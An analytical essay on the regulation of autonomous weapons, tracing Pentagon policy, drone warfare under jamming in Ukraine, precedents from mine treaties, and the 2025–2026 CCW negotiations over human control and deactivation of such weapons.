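On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites a Washington Post report of 26 September that the Pentagon had still not released the new version, so any changes to the rules on lost links were not yet known.

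The order gives few clues. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that strictly to munitions, it would be hard to justify a rule that lets them keep attacking while out of contact. But CSIS wants the revision mainly to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets for many drones at once. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also focuses on definitions.

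The 2023 directive expressly covers weapons that need no operator once activated. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who described it poorly, telling reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The article also reports that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to the defence secretary to ask what the revision would take into account, and had not received an answer.

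### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most need a continuous radio link, and most of those crash or drift off course if jamming, hills or distance cut it. A typical strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, so losing the drone also wastes their work.

Engineers have responded by letting more drones finish an attack on their own once a pilot has picked the target, as the Switchblade does. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as already routine in Ukraine.

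Jamming a command link does not stop drones that fly to preset coordinates, such as the Shahed-136. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles in its campaign against Ukrainian cities. An army can therefore attack on a large scale without a command link, but drones that fly to preset coordinates do not choose their targets.

The evidence is much thinner for drones that lose contact and then choose targets themselves. A CSIS paper calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" and says Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, but it also says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. It may be using the term in two senses, but it does not explain the difference. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal reported the unconfirmed test in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their own link. It notes that flying without a constant link had become fairly common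 by then. The new element was that the drones reportedly had full authority to select targets and kill.

An army can respond to jamming by making the control link harder to disrupt instead of giving machines that authority. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break.

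### What the UN panel reported about Libya

The most famous claim that a weapon attacked without a link to its operator concerns Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had pursued retreating troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the troops down, and that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

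The panel claimed less than the many news reports that called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The word "or" in its account leaves open which weapons hit the retreating troops. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or show that the autonomous mode was on during a particular attack. Wreckage can prove that a munition was present, but usually not who chose its target. The manufacturer says that an operator performs the weapon's missions.

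To settle the matter, investigators would need the munition's settings, a recording of its link or a credible account from the crew. They would need similar evidence to confirm the Ukrainian test.

### Making a weapon harmless without a command

Self-neutralisation works without a communications link because a mechanism inside the weapon makes it harmless after a set time or event. The law has required such mechanisms in some weapons for more than a century.

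After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, loose mines kept sinking civilian ships in Asian waters. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines therefore banned unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their target.

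A deadline that starts when control ends is easy to apply to a loitering munition, but an hour is too long. If jamming began at 02:15, the munition could attack until 03:15, which is later than the commander's own limit and far too late to protect the family. A munition also moves much faster than a drifting mine. At 3 km/h, the mine takes an hour to travel 3 kilometres, while a munition flying at 150 km/h takes 72 seconds.

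The other two Hague rules may be more useful. A munition that leaves its permitted area is like a mine that has broken its mooring, and it could disarm itself at once if it can tell where it is. The Harpy breaks off its dive and returns to searching when a radar goes silent, which the torpedo rule, applied strictly, would forbid. Users would probably resist that rule because this ability is one of the main reasons for building such weapons.

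Newer rules on land mines are in Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which states adopted in 1996. They set figures for anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, for instance when a battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

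If one mine in ten survives the first mechanism, the back-up has to stop at least 99% of the survivors to leave no more than one in a thousand working (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can therefore achieve together what would be difficult for one, as long as the same fault does not disable both.

The protocol applies the same figures to hand-laid anti-personnel mines, but mines in a marked area that military personnel monitor and protect with fencing or other means do not need the mechanism. A similar rule for munitions would allow a longer search while a person supervised it over a working link, and would otherwise require early self-neutralisation.

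A radar-hunting munition is closer to an anti-vehicle mine, which the protocol regulates less strictly. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible," and the protocol sets no percentage or number of days for it. Their back-up must be designed to stop them working once they no longer serve their military purpose. That test suits the border district fairly well, since the radars matter much less after the aircraft have crossed. A timer can approximate the test only if the aircraft cross on schedule.

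None of these rules applies directly to a munition in flight. The Hague Convention covers sea mines and torpedoes, and the protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. The rules are still useful as models, and American diplomats have borrowed from mine law in a proposal in Geneva.

The two treaties also start their time limits at different moments. The Hague one-hour limit starts when control ends, so an enemy can trigger it by jamming the link. The protocol's 30-day limit starts when the mine is in place, so jamming does not affect it. A munition that disarms itself one hour after its search begins gives the enemy no new way to shorten the mission, provided that its clock does not depend on satellite signals. A shorter limit that starts when the link fails protects civilians better, but it brings back the safe zone.

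The protocol's 30-day limit is too long to matter for a weapon that flies for nine hours at most and stops searching when its fuel runs out. Designers could instead apply the protocol's failure rates to the moment when the search should stop. If an army launched 100 munitions a night and one in 1,000 failed to stop on time, about one munition every ten nights would search beyond its limit. With only the first mechanism, and its 10% failure rate, about ten would do so every night.

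A disarmed munition may still leave explosive on the ground. The protocol accepts this to some extent, because a mine with a dead battery no longer works as a mine but still contains explosive. Planners who choose the marsh as a disposal area should therefore record where the munition was due to fall, so that a clearance team can look for it after the fighting.

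## What governments have argued and agreed in Geneva

Digital Watch, which tracks diplomacy on technology, dates the Geneva talks to 2013, when the CCW's members asked for an informal meeting of experts (*GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Off-switches were part of the argument by 2018, when China gave the GGE a position paper listing five features of the weapons it wanted the group to deal with. Such a weapon would be lethal, carry out its whole task without human control, be impossible to terminate once started, strike indiscriminately, and be able to learn to go beyond what people expected of it. A second Chinese paper, in 2022, called weapons with these features unacceptable.

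If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable under China's test, any working off-switch makes it acceptable. A munition that searches a city for nine hours would pass as long as its crew could call it back, even if nobody was watching the city.

The group agreed on something more cautious in 2019. According to the American delegation, that year's report accepted that the law of war could require people to intervene in a weapon's operation, to the extent feasible. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the debate of 1 September 2026 in which the delegation recalled this wording. States had therefore agreed that a power to intervene might sometimes be necessary, but they had not agreed when it would be, or what a state should do if its weapon made intervention impossible.

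(The UN produces these transcripts with speech-recognition software and does not treat them as official records, so single words in them may be wrong.)

### The December 2025 draft and its "and/or"

From 2024 to 2026 the group had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, offered a rolling text in 2024, and delegations revised it for two and a half years.

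In the version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS listed measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control suited to the context. Three of them cover most of what earlier sections have called approval and recall:

- *Mission limits.* The people responsible for a weapon's use should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake on its own.
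- *Changes.* The weapon should not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the flight.
- *Stopping.* States should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The "and/or" allows a munition to have a recall link, a timer, or both. In the border district, a munition with only a timer would have complied with the draft by disarming itself at 03:00, when its approved hour ended. That would not have protected the family by the canal, because the munition dived at 02:35. A munition with only a recall link would also have complied until the enemy started jamming at 02:15. "And" would have required both safeguards, so that each could back up the other, but it would also have ruled out a Harpy that nobody can recall.

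In the draft clause, "in a timely manner" applies to deactivation by a person, but the automatic mechanism has no deadline. A munition that destroyed itself only when its fuel ran out after nine hours would arguably have met the requirement. The version that delegates debated on 1 September 2026 no longer included "and/or". Their comments suggest it asked that weapons could be deactivated or neutralised in a timely manner, which puts a time requirement on both methods but still lets a state choose one.

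### Whether control has to continue after launch

By September 2026, the main dispute was over one sentence on the role of people. The chair had suggested that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with the law. A commander can make that determination before launch, and delegates disagreed about whether people should have to do anything more after that.

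Ireland proposed that people should also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", and specified that this did not mean constant direct control. Norway supported the idea because it read the chair's sentence as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough. Norway's delegate said that it sometimes is, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Norway therefore wanted to add that people must be able to act on a judgement "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

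Pakistan's delegate made a legal point about the word "provided", arguing that a proviso can become a substitute for the thing it qualifies. If a determination by somebody is enough to count as control, a state could satisfy the whole paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack will be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct that a commander can meet by preparing diligently, from capacity, the ability to do something. The commander in the border district took plenty of care over the order but had no capacity to act with the link jammed.

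Israel argued for the opposite change. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Israel objected to the chair's sentence because it might require a human determination for each use. It wanted to replace that sentence with a condition that the weapon's use complies with the law, and to add "measures implemented prior to use" to the factors that count. It thought the text should specify the legal result and let states decide how to achieve it.

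That approach leaves room for unusual designs and for missions where approval alone may well be lawful, such as a one-hour search over open sea. It is less help to the officer who has to sign the order. At 01:45 nobody can inspect the result of a strike that may happen at 02:35, so the officer needs to know beforehand what to do. A requirement to "comply with the law" only repeats a duty the officer already had.

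### Feasibility, and the last seconds of an attack

Singapore objected to the Irish wording on practical grounds. Its delegate argued that requiring people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation would mean constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. The delegate gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for any operator to think and intervene meaningfully. Singapore also wanted to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because the law requires a commander's forecast to be reasonable, not perfect.

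Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return. Finland would have accepted Ireland's text without the words "throughout the operation of the system". It added that autonomous weapons have an advantage here, since their onboard software can abort an attack at any time during the authorised operation.

Finland is right about the point of no return, but this limit affects only a small part of a loitering mission. In the earlier example, the dive from 1,000 metres took ten seconds, and a command had to arrive by the eighth. Before the dive, the munition may have circled for hours, during which it could be recalled. Ireland could have met the objection by writing "until the point of no return". The claim about onboard software is weaker, because software can break off an attack only for reasons that its sensors can detect, and they may not detect a tent.

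Replying directly to Singapore, Norway read the Irish phrase as requiring control only when the law requires a person to make a judgement. At that moment, the person must be able to apply the judgement to the weapon. On this reading, the crew of an air-defence gun need no power to intervene in the half-second between detection and firing, because the law does not expect a fresh judgement from them in that time. An officer with a new photograph and fifteen minutes to spare would need that power, because the law would expect a fresh judgement.

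Sri Lanka was worried by the words "directly or indirectly" and called "indirect" control a loophole. Its delegate feared that the term would reduce human control to "pre-mission programming" or remote oversight, and argued that real-time control is necessary. Bangladesh and Nigeria raised the same concern more mildly and asked for wording to stop indirect control from becoming a formality. Canada welcomed the flexibility and said that people could take the necessary actions before or during an attack.

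Sri Lanka had identified what the phrase would permit. If setting a mission's limits in advance counts as indirect control, then even level five on the earlier scale, where nobody has any part after launch, counts as human control. But Sri Lanka's remedy of requiring real-time control would prohibit too much, including a half-hour search over an empty sea.

The ICRC tried to move the debate from the weapon to its effects. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The delegate agreed with Ireland, France and Switzerland that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. A commander who keeps a munition away from an airfield, for example, controls its effects without intervening again. But the ICRC did not accept that a forecast of those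 effects was enough, and it shared New Zealand's concern that compliance had to extend to action taken after the determination.

To see these differences, suppose the munition over the border district cannot receive commands and the analyst sees the tent at 02:20.

| Wording | Would the mission meet it? |
|---|---|
| The chair's sentence | Yes, if the commander determined before launch that the anticipated effects would be lawful |
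| Ireland's | No, because nobody could act on a new judgement during the search |
| Norway's | No, if the tent is a change that legally requires reassessment |
| Israel's | Yes, if the use complied with the law of war, whatever people could do after launch |

### One word and its place in the sentence

Delegates discussed word order at length. The chair suggested changing the July draft's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", and Israel, Japan, Britain and Australia supported the change. In the new order, "human" clearly describes only the judgement. Israel preferred this because the old phrase, read as a single concept, could lead people to think of continuing human control over a weapon in operation.

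Pakistan objected for the same reason that Israel approved. If the text specifies human judgement but mentions "control" without the word "human", a reader may conclude that a machine can control itself. Pakistan's delegate said that only people do the things that control consists of, such as limiting the area and duration, setting the target profile and keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon. Britain disagreed, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that a force may need.

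Belgium pointed out that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise, since it and many others had first asked for *meaningful* human control. Support for that phrase had been declining for some time. The side-event programme from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a discussion that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The change in the order of these three words may matter to a lawyer who later has to decide whether a munition's built-in timer counts as control. Under "human judgement and control", the lawyer would ask who set the timer and what that person knew. With the new order, the lawyer might accept the existence of the timer as sufficient control.

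### Limits on the mission: duties or a menu

The practical measures from the December draft were still in the text in September, but delegates disagreed about how binding they should be. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Israel wanted an introduction under which measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items. The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum, since they set no maximum area or duration and several required only that users be able to do something. Making them optional as well, it argued, would leave them meaningless. Pakistan proposed a compromise in which the group, if it could not make the list mandatory, would at least not make it optional.

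The United States wanted stronger wording than "can" in the clause on limiting effects, because being able to limit a weapon's effects is not enough to comply with the law. It named three measures that are always necessary: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and taking steps to limit civilian harm. A munition launched on advance approval alone can satisfy all three. The measures that American diplomats described as sometimes not feasible all work after launch.

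The list of limits no longer included the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, and others considered the number part of the "scale" of an operation. Nigeria, the ICRC and Norway asked for it back. Norway's delegate said that capping how many attacks a weapon may make before someone approves more is a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. China wanted to keep only the types of target, because it thought the references to scale, duration and area were too restrictive for varied battlefields.

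China's suggestion would have removed the limits that best protect civilians during a long search, since restricting a weapon to military radars doesn't protect a clinic beside one. That week the ICRC asked to restore a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature. The December draft had referred more loosely to "military objects", and the ICRC pointed out in its working paper that the restriction had gone altogether by July. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for one journey and then returns to ordinary use before the strike.

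Belgium spotted a gap in the clause on changes to the mission. The chair's text required a human to carry out or authorise any substantial change to the mission parameters, but it could be any human. An employee of the manufacturer, for example, could approve a new search area proposed by the munition. Belgium wanted to specify a human operating the system. Israel thought the whole condition was misplaced, since software may lawfully update itself within limits that people set beforehand, and would have prohibited only changes that break the law. Israel's version would remove a useful guarantee for the commander in the border district, because a munition might extend its own search from 03:00 to 04:00 without anyone's approval and still break no law.

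### Two proposals for stopping a weapon

China and the United States both suggested new wording on how to stop a weapon. The Chinese delegate noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose contact, and read out an alternative in English: "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed." Eight years earlier, China had listed the impossibility of termination as one of five features of the weapons that the group should worry about. Under its new wording, developers would have to consider termination but could decide whether to provide it. The two positions are compatible, because China objected in principle only to weapons that had all five features.

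The first of the American proposal's two parts dealt with self-neutralisation. American diplomats disliked "in a timely manner" because the law of war sets no abstract time limits on weapons. They borrowed instead from the CCW's rules on mines and suggested measures, to the extent feasible, to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for. In the border district, that moment comes when the friendly aircraft have crossed, some time after 05:00, but the commander's limit was 03:00. The American test could therefore let a munition stay armed for two hours longer than the commander wanted, unless the approval defined the purpose more narrowly.

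The second part addressed Ireland's worry that hours might pass between a human judgement and the strike. The United States suggested adding measures, again only where feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, and to monitor the weapon and intervene when the law requires it. No major military power came closer that day to writing recall into the text. The measures go beyond an off-switch because they include redirecting a munition to another target, which is sometimes better than losing it.

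The main question is whether a state takes "feasible" to mean only what is feasible with the weapon it has launched or, like the ICRC, also asks whether a recallable weapon would have done the job. The American delegate treated feasibility as a familiar concept, found throughout the duty to take precautions and the CCW's own protocols. It is familiar, but those rules have not settled the question either.

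### From Thursday's draft to Friday night

On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised report, from which he had removed a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he said he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria, Brazil, Germany and several others regretted the removal, and Germany stated that it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations.

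The revision also added the phrase "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors that people should consider when they exercise judgement. Sri Lanka asked the chair to delete it. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate argued that the phrase turned a legal duty into an operational preference and might excuse unmonitored attacks whenever the fighting was intense enough. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had published advice to states before the session. Its representative warned the meeting that the measures now looked like an optional menu.

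Most delegations were nevertheless ready to accept the draft. Norway's delegate compared it to a "razor-thin landing zone" with some rubble still on the runway, and said any further weakening would make it hard to touch down. By Friday, opposition from the United States and Russia had made three diplomats doubt that the group would agree on anything, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

The meeting did agree on a report, late that night. The chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, so official accounts date the report to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch dates it to the early hours of the 5th. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed the result as an agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

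### What the adopted report kept and lost

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the final report with a description of autonomous weapons, an affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It also lists what went missing, and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. Set beside the drafts, the main changes look like this:

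| Subject | December 2025 draft | July to early September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Not mentioned | Required | Cut |
| Traceability | Not mentioned | Required | Cut |
| Explainability | Not mentioned | Required in July, gone by 3 September | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | States to ensure "due regard" | Still under discussion on 1 September | Cut |
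| Design and development | Covered, along with use | Covered | Cut |

The words that later attracted the most attention were not in the December draft, and one of them had been dropped before the final night. Delegates also disagreed about what the words meant. In the 2 September debate, which the United Nations also transcribed, Singapore and Australia supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain observed that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. Britain explained that engineers call an AI system "traceable" if they can reconstruct how it reached its output, but other delegates might take the word to mean that a decision can be traced back to a responsible person.

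Losing predictability matters most for advance approval, because the commander's forecast depends on knowing how the weapon behaves. Part of the idea may remain, since the chair, presenting the report the following week, mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. But an army could meet that requirement with a good training course, even if the weapon behaved erratically.

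The chair and Human Rights Watch describe the text's legal scope differently. Human Rights Watch reports that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law. The chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That phrase came from an American proposal, and Norway had said that it would cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. If the chair described the text accurately, the narrowing was smaller than the critics feared.

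Neither account covers what happened to the clause on timely deactivation. The chair referred to "relevant measures" for exercising control, which could include deactivation in some form, but the phrase is too general to show whether states kept an off-switch, a timer or a choice between them. The drafts don't resolve this, because negotiators were still cutting and renumbering paragraphs on the last day. Legal reviews, for example, moved from paragraph 38 on Thursday to paragraph 37 by Friday evening.

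### The reported deletions

Three weeks later the Washington Post published an account of the last day, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after UN staff had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The two delegations removed the requirement for predictable and reliable operation, the reference to ethics, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

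That last item became the headline, but no measure in the December draft required a person to review each target before each attack. Such a rule would have contradicted the subject of the talks, because a weapon that waits for that review is not autonomous under the group's own definition. The closest measure was a clause on "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular about the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The same clause contained the reference to ethics. The Post's sources were probably describing the loss of the human assessment, which a commander could have carried out before launch. It would have been a safeguard for advance approvals, but a weaker one than a veto over every target.

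Austria's public remarks at the preparatory meeting support the Post's story. Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of changes, some of them fundamental, that "a few delegations" it did not name had introduced at the last minute. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the Post's questions.

Russia's public position fits what the sources described. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important way to ensure compliance, that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The American position is harder to explain. Citing the same Post article, the Xinhua reporter Tan (2026) notes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several that American diplomats helped to remove. A government may be willing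 to follow a rule that it can rewrite, yet oppose including it in a text that could become a treaty.

### What Turkey and the chair put on record

Shortly before the final round, Turkey said it understood the clause on changes to the mission as still letting a weapon act autonomously, for example for navigation or self-protection, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The UN transcript contains no reply from any other delegation.

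This is a fair reading of the clause, because a munition that picks one radar out of several inside its rectangle has not changed its mission. But the commander decides how wide the parameters are. If the order covers the whole border region until further notice, with a list of secondary targets, the munition can do almost anything without modifying its parameters, and the clause never applies. Turkey did not explain whether "self-protection" meant dodging a missile or attacking whoever fired it. It also recorded that references to control do not require constant direct human control at every phase, and that "must" in the text only reflects duties that each state already has.

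In his own statement that evening, the chair addressed the definition. He distinguished a specific group of targets, which the personnel have themselves determined, from a class within which the weapon chooses. This implies that a weapon restricted to a specific group can fall outside the definition, so the measures on limits, changes or deactivation would not apply to it. American policy makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes the Pentagon's description of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

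The chair did not say how recently the personnel must have identified the group. In the earlier example of four launchers photographed at a crossroads, the launchers may have driven off by noon. A munition sent after them would then have to search for anything that looks like them, as a weapon assigned a class of targets does. A state could still describe the mission as an attack on a specific group. Any future treaty would need to close that gap, perhaps by requiring that someone locate the targets within a set time before launch.

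### The Review Conference and the mandate for 2027 and 2028

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. The group had recommended that members endorse the set of elements there, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Most CCW parties already supported negotiating a treaty when the meeting opened. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (55%). Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties in August. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a legally binding instrument to start in 2027. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues that the group had failed to settle in its last week.

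Under the consensus rule, 55% was not enough. Russia had already said that the group should remain a forum for discussion. Turkey did not want the group's work to be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. China and Britain hoped for a new mandate that everyone could accept, which in practice meant one acceptable to Russia and the United States.

According to Løvold, the members agreed that the group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and gave it 2027 and 2028 to do so. This is a modest advance on the old mandate, because the group can now draft the instrument itself rather than only formulate elements of one. The members did not settle the instrument's legal status, so it could become either a protocol as binding as the CCW's rules on mines or a political declaration. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported the outcome as a failure to deliver binding rules,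 and humanitarian groups warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

The new group can reopen any of the wording from September. Ireland and Norway can ask again for people to keep the ability to act on their judgement after launch, and the United States can offer its clause on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack. Any single government can still block either proposal.
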